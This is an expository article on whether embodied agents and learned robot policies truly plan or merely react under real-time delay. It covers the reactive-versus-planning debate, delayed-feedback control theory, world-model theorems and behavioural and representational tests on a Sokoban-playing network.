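# Emergence of goal-directed planning in embodied agents operating under real-time constraints

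## What planning, reacting and acting in real time mean

An embodied agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a body. Examples include wheeled robots, robot arms, self-driving cars and simulated creatures in games. Engineers have traditionally given such agents a planner, a program that works out a course of action before the body moves. Many newer robots have no such program and instead use a neural network trained end to end to turn camera images into motor commands, yet their behaviour can still look far-sighted. Planning has "emerged" in such a network if training produced it without anyone programming it in. This is hard to establish because a well-trained habit and a quick calculation can produce exactly the same movements. Time pressure also limits how much a robot can plan, because the world keeps changing while it computes.

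### A robot, a doorway and a box

Suppose a robot is driving along a corridor at 1 metre per second. The doorway to the room it has to reach is three metres ahead. A box may be standing in that doorway, and on this run it is. A second doorway, on the left, leads to the same room by a longer route.

A reactive controller chooses an action directly from the current observation, or from an estimate of the current state, without representing and comparing future courses of action. Two rules might be enough for the doorway. The robot steers towards the goal, but if the depth camera shows that the gap ahead is narrower than the robot, it steers for the nearest gap that is wide enough. The program reapplies these rules many times a second. The robot swings left and goes through the second doorway, though no part of the program ever represents the whole route.

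An explicit planner uses a map to list candidate routes. For example, the robot could go through the first doorway while pushing the box aside, which takes 7 seconds with some risk of getting stuck, or go round by the second, which takes 9 seconds with no risk. The planner estimates where each route would lead, scores the results against the goal, and sends the motors the first movement of the best-scoring route. This is planning in the full sense, because the robot represents future actions or their consequences, evaluates them against a goal, and uses the result to choose what it does now.

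Suppose a trained network is in control. During training it drove through thousands of corridors, turning early worked well, and its weights came to link the sight of a box in a doorway to a left turn. When the box comes into view, one pass through the network's layers produces that turn without simulating a route. The turn matches a planner's choice because training stored the answer in the weights. This is called amortised planning, after the accounting practice of spreading a cost over many later uses. When it acts, an amortised policy computes in the same way as a reactive controller. They differ in where their responses came from and how closely those responses follow what a planner would have chosen.

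All three robots can leave the same track on the floor. A track records one action for each situation along the route. If the map is fixed and the planner makes no random choices, the planner also returns one action per situation, so from the outside it is a function from situations to actions. Any rule or network that returns the same actions in the few situations on this route will follow the same route.

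The two rules, the planner and the network can behave differently off the route. Suppose the robot passed the second doorway a minute ago and found it locked. The two rules still send it there. A planner that has entered the lock on its map will compare pushing the box with taking another route. The network may do well if it has some memory of the lock and its training covered a similar combination, but otherwise it may drive up to the locked door. So anyone who wants to distinguish planning from behavior that only looks like it has to change the scene, or the network's internal activity, and observe the effect.

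Shakey, a wheeled robot that drove around a suite of rooms and pushed boxes at the Stanford Research Institute, met this case more than fifty years ago. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the design of an experiment in which the researchers put a box in front of a door on Shakey's route without entering it in the robot's model of the world. A vision routine was to find the path blocked, measure the box and add it to the model. PLANEX, the program that supervised execution, would then look for another way to carry out the same plan and find one through a different room. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) reports that the robot did make such a detour. Shakey could reuse its stored plan without a new search by its planner because the plan had blanks in place of particular doors, and PLANEX filled them in differently.

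### The terms of control

A policy is the learned function that turns observations, and any memory of them, into actions, whatever its internal design. In *From World Models to World Action Models*, a tutorial for roboticists, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) note that the same function can take the form of a pipeline of separate modules, a fast system paired with a slow one, or a single end-to-end network.

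Agents often store memory in a hidden state, the internal vector that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. The network computes the new hidden state, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), from the old one and the latest observation oₜ, and the policy π then computes the action, aₜ = π(hₜ). A hidden state lets the doorway robot keep track of the box after its camera has turned away. It could also hold an intended route, but the fact that an agent remembers past observations is not evidence that it plans.

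A forward model is an internal predictor of how the body or the world will change, given an action. It can be written as ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where s is the state, a is the action, and the hat marks a prediction. Robotics papers often use "world model" to mean much the same thing, but they often use it more loosely too. The 2026 survey *World Model for Robot Learning* counts a system as a world model only if it predicts how the future changes with what the robot does, which excludes systems that only generate plausible video.

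Control is closed-loop when each new observation can correct the next action, and open-loop when the robot carries out a fixed sequence without using new observations. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, did not call a robot "reactive" if it follows a plan without checking that its actions had their intended effects. She used the word to mean responsive to change, so a planner that keeps replanning qualifies. The narrower sense defined above concerns how the agent chooses an action, and it excludes such a planner however quickly it responds.

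Two training methods produce most of the policies discussed here. In imitation learning, a network is trained on recordings of a human or another controller until it outputs the demonstrator's action for the same observation. If the demonstrator planned, the network may learn to reproduce the planned actions without learning to plan. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and collects rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely, without separately learning a model of the world. A reward for entering the room arrives seconds after the turn that made it possible, so training can favour early turns that lead to later reward, even in a network that never predicts what will follow. The term "model-free" describes the training procedure and leaves open whether something like a forward model forms inside the weights, since predicting may help to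 earn reward.

Real-time control adds two quantities that are easy to confuse, control frequency and latency. Control frequency is the number of commands the robot issues per second. At 50 Hz, each control step lasts 20 milliseconds, in which the doorway robot moves 2 centimetres. Latency is the time between taking an observation and carrying out the action computed from it. A robot can have both a high control frequency and a long latency. For example, it may issue a command every 20 milliseconds, with each command computed from an image that is 200 milliseconds old and was taken 20 centimetres further back. If a planner needs two seconds, only a metre of corridor remains by the time it outputs the left turn, unless the robot slowed down or stopped to wait, and stopping is itself an action with drawbacks.

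A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, that maps camera images and an instruction in words to actions, often a short sequence at a time. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, call most VLAs "primarily reactive" because they are trained to map the current observation, a short history and the instruction to the next action, without modelling what other actions would have caused.

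A world-action model (WAM) is a robot policy trained to predict both actions and future observations, usually camera images. Some WAMs generate the images first, and a separate module then infers the actions from them. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the field has moved to joint designs, in which one network produces both.

### Predicting, comparing, and doing so while acting

The word "planning" often covers three different things an agent might do: predict, compare alternatives, and do either of these at the moment of acting. An agent that does one doesn't necessarily do the others, and much confusion about robots comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for all three.

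An agent can predict without planning. The doorway robot, with its 200 milliseconds of latency, could use a forward model to estimate where it will be when its next command takes effect, then apply the two reactive rules to that estimate. Delay can make such forecasts necessary for good control. But the robot would still only be reacting, because it would use the predicted position in place of an outdated one without weighing alternatives.

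Comparison requires at least two candidates and a way to score them, and many systems that predict have no such step. Zhang and colleagues describe a WAM as reasoning explicitly about how actions transform the world towards a desired state, yet their general formula describes sampling one forecast and one action sequence together, given the current observation and the instruction. It includes no step for generating a second sequence or scoring the first, though some designers add one. Comparison can also occur with hardly any prediction. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may compute a score for "left", "right" and "straight on" and take the highest. Each score summarizes how well that choice tended to turn out in training, and the computation need not represent the second doorway or the way to it.

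The timing of prediction and comparison also matters. An engineer can run a planner on a million simulated corridors and train a network to copy its answers. These amortised answers come from real prediction and comparison, but all of it happens before the robot's run begins. WAMs raise the same issue less obviously, because some developers use forecasting only as an additional training exercise, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, a WAM need not contain a separate world model when it runs. "At the moment of acting" should cover more than the last 20 milliseconds. A robot that compared two routes three seconds ago and is still following the better one acts on a plan, because it made the comparison during the run and the result still determines what it does.

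Labels based on a system's inputs and outputs do not settle whether it plans or reacts. Lu and colleagues class most VLAs as reactive based on their training objectives and outputs, which is a sensible default. But a training objective determines which outputs earn a low error, and we can infer little from it about the intermediate steps a large network takes to produce them. Similarly, a network that generates a convincing image of the robot passing through the second doorway may choose its actions without relying on that image.

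### The dispute over stored answers

Roboticists argued over much of this in the 1980s, prompted by how slowly robots deliberated. Fikes and colleagues reported that Shakey's planner took from 3 to 14 minutes to produce plans of four to seven steps. The doorway robot would travel 185 metres in three minutes. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, also complained that such robots were slow, but he attributed most of the delay to perception and building world models, and little to planning. These accounts can both be true if a robot planned once and then spent hours observing its surroundings. Brooks proposed doing without a complete world model, which he thought impossible to obtain and "not at all necessary for agents to act in a competent manner". He argued that simple circuits connecting sensors to motors could together produce sensible behaviour.

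Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, kept the planner but ran it before the robot starts. The planner constructs one "universal plan" that contains every ordinary plan, and events then determine which part of it the robot carries out. This is amortised planning, with the plan stored as symbols instead of weights.

Two years later, in *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg objected to the size of universal plans. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can find itself in 2ⁿ situations, which is about a thousand for ten sensors and about a billion for thirty. He counted the possible universal plans and the possible circuits of a given size, and found that a circuit able to hold a typical plan needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates. Allowing slightly inaccurate actions does not help, because even deciding whether to act at all needs that many. He accepted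 approximate stored plans for activities such as locomotion, and he did not object to preparing for every reasonably likely event. He held that an agent must be able to think about other situations when they arise.

### Why learned policies reopen it

Like a universal plan, a neural network that steers a robot is a fixed mechanism that turns each situation into an immediate action. Networks control robots from images far richer than a 64-by-64 grid of black and white pixels, although the counting argument made in 1989 implies that this should be hopeless. Even that small grid has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

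The arithmetic holds for an arbitrary function, which has no pattern to exploit, but useful behaviour is full of patterns. Nearly every image of a box in a doorway calls for the same turn, whatever the colour of the box. Ginsberg's hard case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman's early reply, presented Blockhead, a program that used the pattern in the problem to solve it efficiently without classical planning. At the time, designers had to find such patterns and build them in. Ginsberg complained that another solution to the same puzzle worked only because its author had assumed sensors made for the purpose. Training now finds these patterns from data, which is the main reason stored answers cover far more situations than Ginsberg expected.

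His objection still applies to unusual situations. A universal plan with a missing entry could at least include an instruction to call a planner, an option he discussed. An ordinary trained network has no visible gaps, and it issues a velocity command for the locked second doorway as promptly as for a familiar open one, whether or not anything in its training is relevant.

Deadlines make the problem harder. *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, a later theoretical treatment of the dispute, notes that complete universal plans are trivial to construct without a limit on storage or without a limit on computing time, since an agent could then store every answer or run a full planner at every step. A robot with 20 milliseconds per step and a fixed number of weights faces both limits, so it has to either accept that it can't handle some situations or find moments when it has time to plan.

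An agent with fixed machinery can still plan. Ginsberg observed that a computer running a planning program is a collection of gates wired together, so a circuit can implement a planner as well as a lookup table. Brooks, discussing work by Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, noted that an observer can properly speak of an agent's goals even when its designers have compiled every explicit goal out of the running program. Goal-directed behaviour is therefore weak evidence for planning. This caused little trouble in the 1980s, because whoever wrote a robot's program knew what was in it. The weights of a trained network are learned rather than written by hand, so if a robot controlled by one turns left three metres before the box, its makers cannot tell from the code whether it is giving a stored response or running a short search. It may even do one on some runs and the other on others.

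## How delay changes the control problem and when it forces prediction

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), leaves out the time an agent needs to compute. In an MDP, an agent in state s takes action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent collects a reward. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, what happens next doesn't depend on anything earlier. However long the agent spends choosing, its action takes effect in the state it observed. This suits chess, where the board stays still between moves. But a robot rolling down a corridor moves between observing its position and carrying out a command, so sometimes it can choose well only by predicting where it will be when the command reaches its wheels.

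### When the world does not wait

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common workarounds. Researchers pause the simulator while the policy computes, or they make sure that the policy answers in negligible time. A real robot can't use the first workaround, and a large network can't use the second. Ramstedt and Pal instead give the agent exactly one step to choose. While the world responds to action aₜ, the agent computes aₜ₊₁:

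next state: sₜ₊₁ drawn from p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

next action: aₜ₊₁ drawn from π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The policy π needs aₜ as an input because the state alone no longer determines what comes next. If the doorway robot is two metres from the box and already turning left, it will end up somewhere different than if its last command was to drive straight on. The pair (sₜ, aₜ) contains the missing information. Ramstedt and Pal proved that acting in real time in the original world is equivalent to taking turns in an enlarged world whose states are such pairs. This enlarged world is the same as an MDP with a constant one-step delay.

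A longer delay adds more actions to the state. If the newest observation is k steps old, the state of the delayed MDP is

(sₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁),

the last state the agent has seen and every action it has sent since. With |S| ordinary states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A|ᵏ such combinations. Four actions and a delay of three steps make the state space 4³ = 64 times larger. The doorway robot's 200 milliseconds of latency cover ten steps at 50 Hz, and with four actions that makes it over a million times larger.

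The list of actions matters most when the robot's behaviour varies. If the doorway robot always drives at 1 metre per second, the position it acts on is always 20 centimetres out of date, and the network can learn during training to turn that much earlier. But if the robot brakes to half speed midway through its 200 milliseconds of latency, it travels only 15 centimetres, so no single correction fits both cases. The old image is the same in both, and only the record of recent commands distinguishes them.

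A policy can use that record in two ways. It can take all of it as input and learn a response to each combination it meets, or it can use a forward model to apply the recent commands to the old state and estimate the current one. The main attraction of prediction under delay is that in a deterministic world this estimate can be exact, which shrinks the problem back to its original size.

*Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a policy's input leaves out the actions it has already sent, the effect of a new action depends on those missing actions. Training keeps changing how the policy chooses them, so the environment's rules appear to change during learning, even if its physics is fixed and deterministic.

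Supplying the actions doesn't make learning easy either. Ramstedt and Pal tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on standard simulated control tasks and on real-time versions with a single step of lag. SAC performed worse on the real-time versions. It learns a score for each action in each state, but with the lag, a newly chosen action affects neither the current reward nor the next physical state. SAC therefore needs two updates to learn an effect it could learn in one without the lag. Ramstedt and Pal's own algorithm, which builds the lag into its learning rule, outperformed SAC on the real-time tasks.

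### What slow computation costs

Much of a robot's latency comes from its own network, so its designers partly choose how large the delay is. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, calculated what this choice can cost. In their setting the world keeps running when the agent has no action ready, and a default behaviour takes over, such as standing still or repeating the last command. Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with an ideal policy that acts at every step without delay. They split it into three parts:

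total regret = learning regret + inaction regret + delay regret

Suppose T seconds have passed, each step of the world lasts m seconds, and the agent acts once every i seconds. In the worst case the parts grow as follows:

- learning regret: at least in proportion to √(T/i)
- inaction regret: in proportion to (T/i) × (i − m)/m
- delay regret: at least in proportion to (T/i) × (1 − pᵏ)

Here k is the number of world steps that pass during one computation, and p measures how predictable the world is. Each state-action pair has a most likely next state, and p is the lowest probability of that state across all pairs.

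Learning regret is the loss from exploring and making beginners' mistakes, and it occurs even in turn-based games. With a good algorithm, it grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average loss per second shrinks towards zero.

Inaction regret comes from the steps that the default behaviour controls. An agent that acts once every 70 steps leaves the other 69 to the default, and in the worst case the resulting regret per second stays the same however long the agent trains.

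Delay regret comes from actions that suit a state the world has already left. The proof uses a toy world with many states in a ring, each with its own correct action. At each step, the world stays in its current state with probability p and otherwise moves to the next one. With p = 0.99, an action that arrives 5 steps late is wrong about 5% of the time, and one that arrives 70 steps late is wrong about half the time. When p equals 1, the world is deterministic and delay regret vanishes. Delay regret is calculated for the best possible policy under the delay, including any useful forecasting, so it is the loss that prediction cannot remove.

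Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. The inaction formula assumes that the default behaviour is always a poor choice, but repeating the last command is right in a straight, empty corridor. Riemer and colleagues also give a tighter version of the delay bound that counts only changes that alter the best action. A flickering light in the corridor, for example, makes the next image harder to predict but doesn't change what the robot should do, so this version ignores it. They also assume that computing time doesn't depend on the situation, so their analysis excludes agents that learn when to compute for longer.

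A larger network may choose better actions and still earn less reward because it is slower. Riemer and colleagues measured the effect on simulated Game Boy games running at about 60 frames per second. When each computation had to finish before the next could start, a network with 1 million parameters acted every 5 frames, while one with 100 million acted every 70 frames, or about every 1.2 seconds. Each copy of the network ran on a single processor core. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but the larger network would still be slower on the same machine.

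One proposed solution is to run many copies of the network with staggered starts. If one computation takes 70 frames, 70 copies that start one frame apart deliver an action every frame. The agent no longer sits idle between actions, but every action is still 70 frames late. In *Pokémon Blue*, a game that mostly pauses until the player acts, 100-million-parameter agents with staggered copies won battles and caught creatures faster than those that computed one action at a time. Progress per button press did not differ significantly, so the gain came from pressing buttons more often.

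Delay matters more in *Tetris*, because the pieces fall whether or not the player acts. Riemer and colleagues trained the same small network in every *Tetris* run and imposed the timing of larger ones, so the results isolate the effect of slowness and don't show whether a larger network would have played better. Agents that computed one action at a time did no better than random play, even with the timing of a 1-million-parameter network. Staggered agents scored much higher, even with the timing of a billion-parameter network, whose actions arrived 596 frames (about ten seconds) late. All the agents played well below human level, and the researchers doubt that more intricate play would be possible with such delays.

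In their Atari tests, how well agents coped with delay depended heavily on how predictable the game was. Agents struggled to stay at human level in *Boxing*, where the opponent is erratic, with a delay of only three frames, or 50 milliseconds. *Krull* is predictable enough that agents beat the human score despite a substantial delay. A robot can fill the gaps between computations by outputting several actions from each one, but Riemer and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove the delay.

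### Running the layers in parallel

Staggering needs a complete copy of the network for every frame of delay. Anokin and colleagues instead run the layers of a single network at the same time. While the second layer processes the first layer's output for one observation, the first layer processes the next observation. If a network has three layers and each takes one step, it delivers an action every three steps when the layers run in sequence and every step when they run in parallel. Parallel execution removes the inaction but does not shorten the delay, because each observation still has to pass through all three layers and is three steps old when it affects an action.

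Removing layers would shorten the delay but limit what the network can compute. As a compromise, Anokin and colleagues add temporal skip connections, which carry information from the observation or an early layer directly to a later layer. The newest observation can then influence the action after one step, while older observations have been processed by more layers. In this example, an observation two steps old can pass through at most two layers before the robot acts, so the designer has to trade fresh information against depth of processing.

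| How a three-layer network runs | Steps between actions | Age of newest observation used | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in sequence | 3 | 3 steps | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Layers in parallel | 1 | 3 steps | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| In parallel, with skip connections | 1 | 1 step | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.31 |

The last four columns give scores for simulated bodies learning to run, walk or hop, where 1 is the score of SAC without delay. All three networks also received recent actions as input. The figures for sequential execution are estimates that assume a three-layer network is exactly three times slower without parallel execution. Acting more often raised the scores of all four bodies. Using fresher observations raised two scores and lowered the other two, but Anokin and colleagues report that over a wider range of delays, skip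 connections matched or beat the alternatives in nearly every case.

HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, remained well below its undelayed score. To test whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers trained the network with skip connections to copy an undelayed policy that scored about 11,000. The copy scored about 7,600, close to the 7,900 the same design reached by learning on its own. This suggests that the network's design limits the score, because it processes the newest observations too little to match the undelayed policy.

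Old observations can still be useful to a planner. Anokin and colleagues give the example of a maze whose layout stays the same while the agent moves, so the slower paths could work out a route while the faster ones track the agent's position. In the corridor, a door that was locked 200 milliseconds ago is probably still locked, but the robot has moved. Their experiments only partly support this division of labour. A simulated four-legged walker performed poorly when they removed its fast connections and kept some of its score when they removed the slow ones. This fits their idea that later layers refine quick actions, but the test did not involve choosing a route.

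### A proof that delay can require prediction

In *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model*, Volkinshtein and Meir (2018) ask when a controller can cope with delay only by predicting. The question comes from biology. In primates, visual feedback can take 200 to 300 milliseconds to guide an arm movement, but a fast movement lasts about 150 milliseconds, so it can end before vision has any effect on it.

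They define a forward model by what the controller's memory makes it possible to work out. Let x(t) be the true state of the body at time t, m(t) the controller's memory, and D the delay. The controller has a forward model if some function F always gives the exact current state from the memory and the old observation:

x(t) = F(m(t), x(t − D)).

Their theorem states that a controller must have such a model if four conditions hold. The body must be deterministic, and every task must be solvable from every state the body can reach. The controller must perform every possible sequence of tasks correctly, including new tasks that arrive without warning. Finally, for any two different states, at least one task must call for different initial commands.

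The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the doorway robot performs every task correctly but has no forward model. Then there must be two occasions on which its memory and its old observation are identical but its true position differs, say 2.0 metres along the corridor on the first and 2.2 metres on the second. If its task is then to reach the 2.1-metre mark as quickly as possible, the controller has the same inputs both times, so it sends the same command. But the right command (ignoring momentum) is forwards on the first occasion and backwards on the second, so the controller gets one of them wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

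This argument depends on the variety of tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a body moves along a line between −1 and 1 and has to reach a target in the shortest time. The best controller pushes at full strength towards the target. If the target can be anywhere on the line, the controller needs information about which side of it the body is on, and the theorem applies. If the only targets are the two ends, the controller can simply push towards the end it is given, without memory or any information about the body's position. A policy trained on a single task in one corridor may be closer to the second case.

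The theorem establishes less than the paper's title suggests. A list of recent commands counts as a forward model under this definition, because someone who knew the physics could calculate the present state from the list and the old observation. The controller must have access to that information, but it need not hold an estimate of the current position. The result also assumes exact performance and a body free of random disturbances, which no real robot has. Volkinshtein and Meir expect approximate performance to require some kind of approximate forward model, but they leave that open. They also note that their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a task that fails them may still require a forward model. For smooth arm movements towards a target, for example, their proof covers the case where the time allowed varies from task to task, but does not settle the case where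 it is always the same.

### Predictors that emerge from reward alone

Training without a prediction objective can produce something like a forward model, at least in simple simulations. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) let agents see true observations only occasionally, a method they called "observational dropout". At each step, the policy received the true observation with probability p. Otherwise it received the output of a second network, which computed a substitute from the previous observation (real or substituted) and the last action. They trained both networks together using only the task reward, and never rewarded the second network for matching the true observations.

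In one task, an agent had to swing a hanging pole upright by moving a cart and then keep it balanced. It succeeded with 10% of the observations, an average of one every ten steps, and with 5% it succeeded about half of the time. To test whether the second network had learned how the pole moves, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the world that this network generated and then moved them to the real simulation. Some of these policies could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. This worked best with networks from agents that had seen roughly 3 to 5% of observations. Agents that saw much more did not need the substitutes, and their second networks never learned the dynamics.

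The predictors modeled only the parts of the world that the task required. In one generated world the pole came to rest at a slant, but this did little harm because an occasional real observation was enough to keep the pole balanced. In a grid world where agents collected apples and avoided fires, a typical predictor worked for moves down and to the right but not for the other directions. In a car-racing game, agents could still drive around the track with 70% of the images missing. The predictor anticipated some bends, but it also predicted one that did not exist, and this error lasted until the next real image arrived.

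The experiment's design encouraged this outcome, because the second network had to produce something in the format of an observation and a small policy had to act on it as though it were real. When Freeman and colleagues gave their grid-world agents a less structured second network, the researchers could find no interpretable resemblance between its outputs and the next observation, yet the agents performed almost as well. Those agents may have used the second network as a general-purpose memory. If so, good performance with missing observations is weak evidence of prediction unless someone also checks what the network has learned.

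Missing observations also differ from late ones. After a gap, a real observation arrives and corrects the accumulated errors at once. With constant latency, the agent never sees the present, and its forecast always has to cover the same interval. So although the experiment shows that reward can produce a predictor when the agent can't see, a robot with 200 milliseconds of latency may not learn one.

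### When little prediction is needed

Delay causes trouble only if something relevant changes in the meantime. A robot that slows from 1 metre per second to 10 centimetres per second reduces its position error from 20 centimetres to 2 without predicting anything, though it takes ten times as long to arrive. Balancing a pole that is already nearly upright is easy for another reason, which is that many different models of the pole lead to corrections that work. Freeman and colleagues showed that a controller designed for a randomly chosen, wrong model will often balance the real pole.

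Tests on a simulated infant suggest that an agent can learn an easy task despite delayed senses. In *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model*, López, Lenz and colleagues (2025) trained the infant, MIMo, to touch a stationary target in front of it with its right hand. They delayed all its senses by 0, 50 or 200 milliseconds. MIMo learned the task at every delay but took longer when the delay was longer. At 200 milliseconds, its hand followed a noisy path that reminded the researchers of ataxia, a disorder of coordination.

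People are thought to compensate for such delays with forward models involving the cerebellum. López and colleagues note that they left this mechanism out, but they didn't test a version of MIMo that included it, so the shaky movements may have another cause. MIMo was rewarded for touching the target, which a clumsy reach can eventually do. A moving target, or a penalty for knocking things over on the way, would have been a harder test.

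Even when delay forces prediction, the prediction may be very short. The doorway robot has to extrapolate only 20 centimetres from its last image to know where it is now, and the doorway is three metres away. Knowing its present position doesn't settle whether it should push the box or take the other route.

### Whether general agents must contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves more broadly, without relying on delay, that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The paper presents this as an answer to Brooks's case for doing without world models.

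Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and it returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal in this family, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the permitted failure rate. The agent fully observes the environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed rules. Every state is reachable from every other.

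Under these conditions, someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent, the limit on the error is 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to about 0.14. Longer sequences of subgoals lower the limit, so even a fairly unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences. Rare events are an exception because the error can be large relative to a very small probability, so the agent may never have learned about some unlikely transitions.

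The method recovers transition probabilities by giving an agent either-or goals. Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that can either repair a broken machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice indicates which course is more likely to succeed. By changing the alternatives and seeing when the choice switches, an experimenter can narrow down the probabilities behind it. The argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A second theorem shows that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next state and still reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities.

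The theorem doesn't directly apply to a robot with latency, because the robot never observes the current state. Adding the recent commands to the state, as in the delayed MDP, solves this. Other conditions are harder to meet. A robot that falls down stairs may be unable to climb back up, which violates the condition that every state is reachable from every other. The friction of its wheels also changes as they wear, which violates the condition that the dynamics stay fixed.

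Of the theorem's conditions, broad competence matters most for the robots discussed so far. The two-target controller on the line succeeds without information about its position, and the grid-world agents succeed with a predictor that covers only two of the four directions. These cases don't contradict the theorem, because none of these agents has shown competence across the family of goals the theorem requires. But they show that success at one task or a few similar ones, which is all most robot policies have demonstrated, is poor evidence for a world model.

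Even if a robot did meet all the conditions, the theorem would not settle whether it plans. "Contain" here means that an outsider could reconstruct the model from the robot's choices, just as Volkinshtein and Meir count a list of old commands as a forward model. The theorem applies both to a planner and to a vast table that stores the right action for every history and every goal, like one of Schoppers's universal plans extended to all goals. An experimenter could recover the transition probabilities by querying the table thousands of times, although the table only looks up and returns one entry per query.

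## Tests that separate planning from reaction

Researchers have four ways to tell planning from stored answers. They can change the scene and watch how the agent behaves, try to read its future actions from its internal activity, edit that activity and watch what happens, or work out the algorithm in its weights. Each kind of evidence is harder to get than the last, and harder for a purely reactive agent to produce.

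### What a reactive agent could do to pass

In a behavioural test, an experimenter blocks the usual route, moves the goal or gives the agent extra time before its first move. A reactive agent can do well on all three tests. The doorway robot's two steering rules already produce a detour, and a policy that takes the goal as an input can store a good first move for each of many goals. Extra time can help a robot that never looks ahead, because its camera takes more pictures while it waits and averaging them gives a better estimate of where the box is. Feeding the network the same image repeatedly rules out that explanation, but extra time may still help without planning if the network needs several passes to process a cluttered scene.

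Judging by behaviour alone can also underrate a planner. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes described in text. They then used its internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of where the agent, the goal and the walls were. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Those moves could have come from good planning on an inaccurate map, though some wrong moves would match a rough map by chance.

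Researchers decode future actions by training a probe, a small separate model that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict at the three-metre mark that the doorway robot will turn left two seconds later, the robot's internal activity contains information about the future. But a reactive robot's activity would also contain that information if the robot had just seen a box in the doorway, because the box is enough to predict the turn.

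A causal intervention changes the internal activity so that the probe reads a different plan, and the experimenter checks whether the agent carries out the new plan. A reactive agent also passes if the edit changes something it reacts to. For example, writing "I will not go through the first doorway" into a network may have the same effect as writing "the first doorway is blocked", and the two steering rules would then turn the robot left. It is stronger evidence of planning if editing one later step makes the agent rearrange the steps around it to fit.

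The last kind of evidence is a description of how the network's weights produce possible futures, compare them and use the result to control the motors. A reactive agent has no such mechanism, so it could pass this test only if researchers described it incorrectly, for example because they understood only part of the network or used a word like "search" too loosely.

### A puzzle player that benefits from waiting

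Researchers have run all of these tests on one network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). This recurrent network's hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for every square. In the main version, three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so a calculation can continue while the player walks. Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning, without a planner or a model of the game.

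They deliberately judged it by its behaviour. A definition of planning based on mechanism, they noted, would exclude a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly, and they doubted that it should. This leaves amortised planning inside the category they were testing for. They looked for signs that one would expect from a planner, and found several:

- The DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.
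- When they trained it on only 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, its success on new levels was 6.5 percentage points below its success on the training levels. The gap for a smaller DRC was 33.5 points.
- It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.
- Forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the wait.

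Solving new levels was weak evidence for a remembered plan. A deep feedforward network, which keeps nothing in memory between moves, solved 96% of the same levels, and a plain convolutional network solved 92%. The gain from waiting is stronger evidence, because the board doesn't change while the player stands still, so the network gets more computation but no new information.

But more computation can help with things other than planning. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that there are tasks on which policies with less computing time do arbitrarily worse than policies with more. The proof applies to hard calculations in general, whether or not they involve the future. They also trained networks that apply one block of weights a varying number of times. Extra repetitions helped considerably in tasks that require long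 sequences of steps, but only marginally in continuous navigation tasks. This pattern would be expected if the extra repetitions supported planning, but the networks had been trained with them. Guez and colleagues ran a stricter test by giving a trained network extra computing time that it had not had in training.

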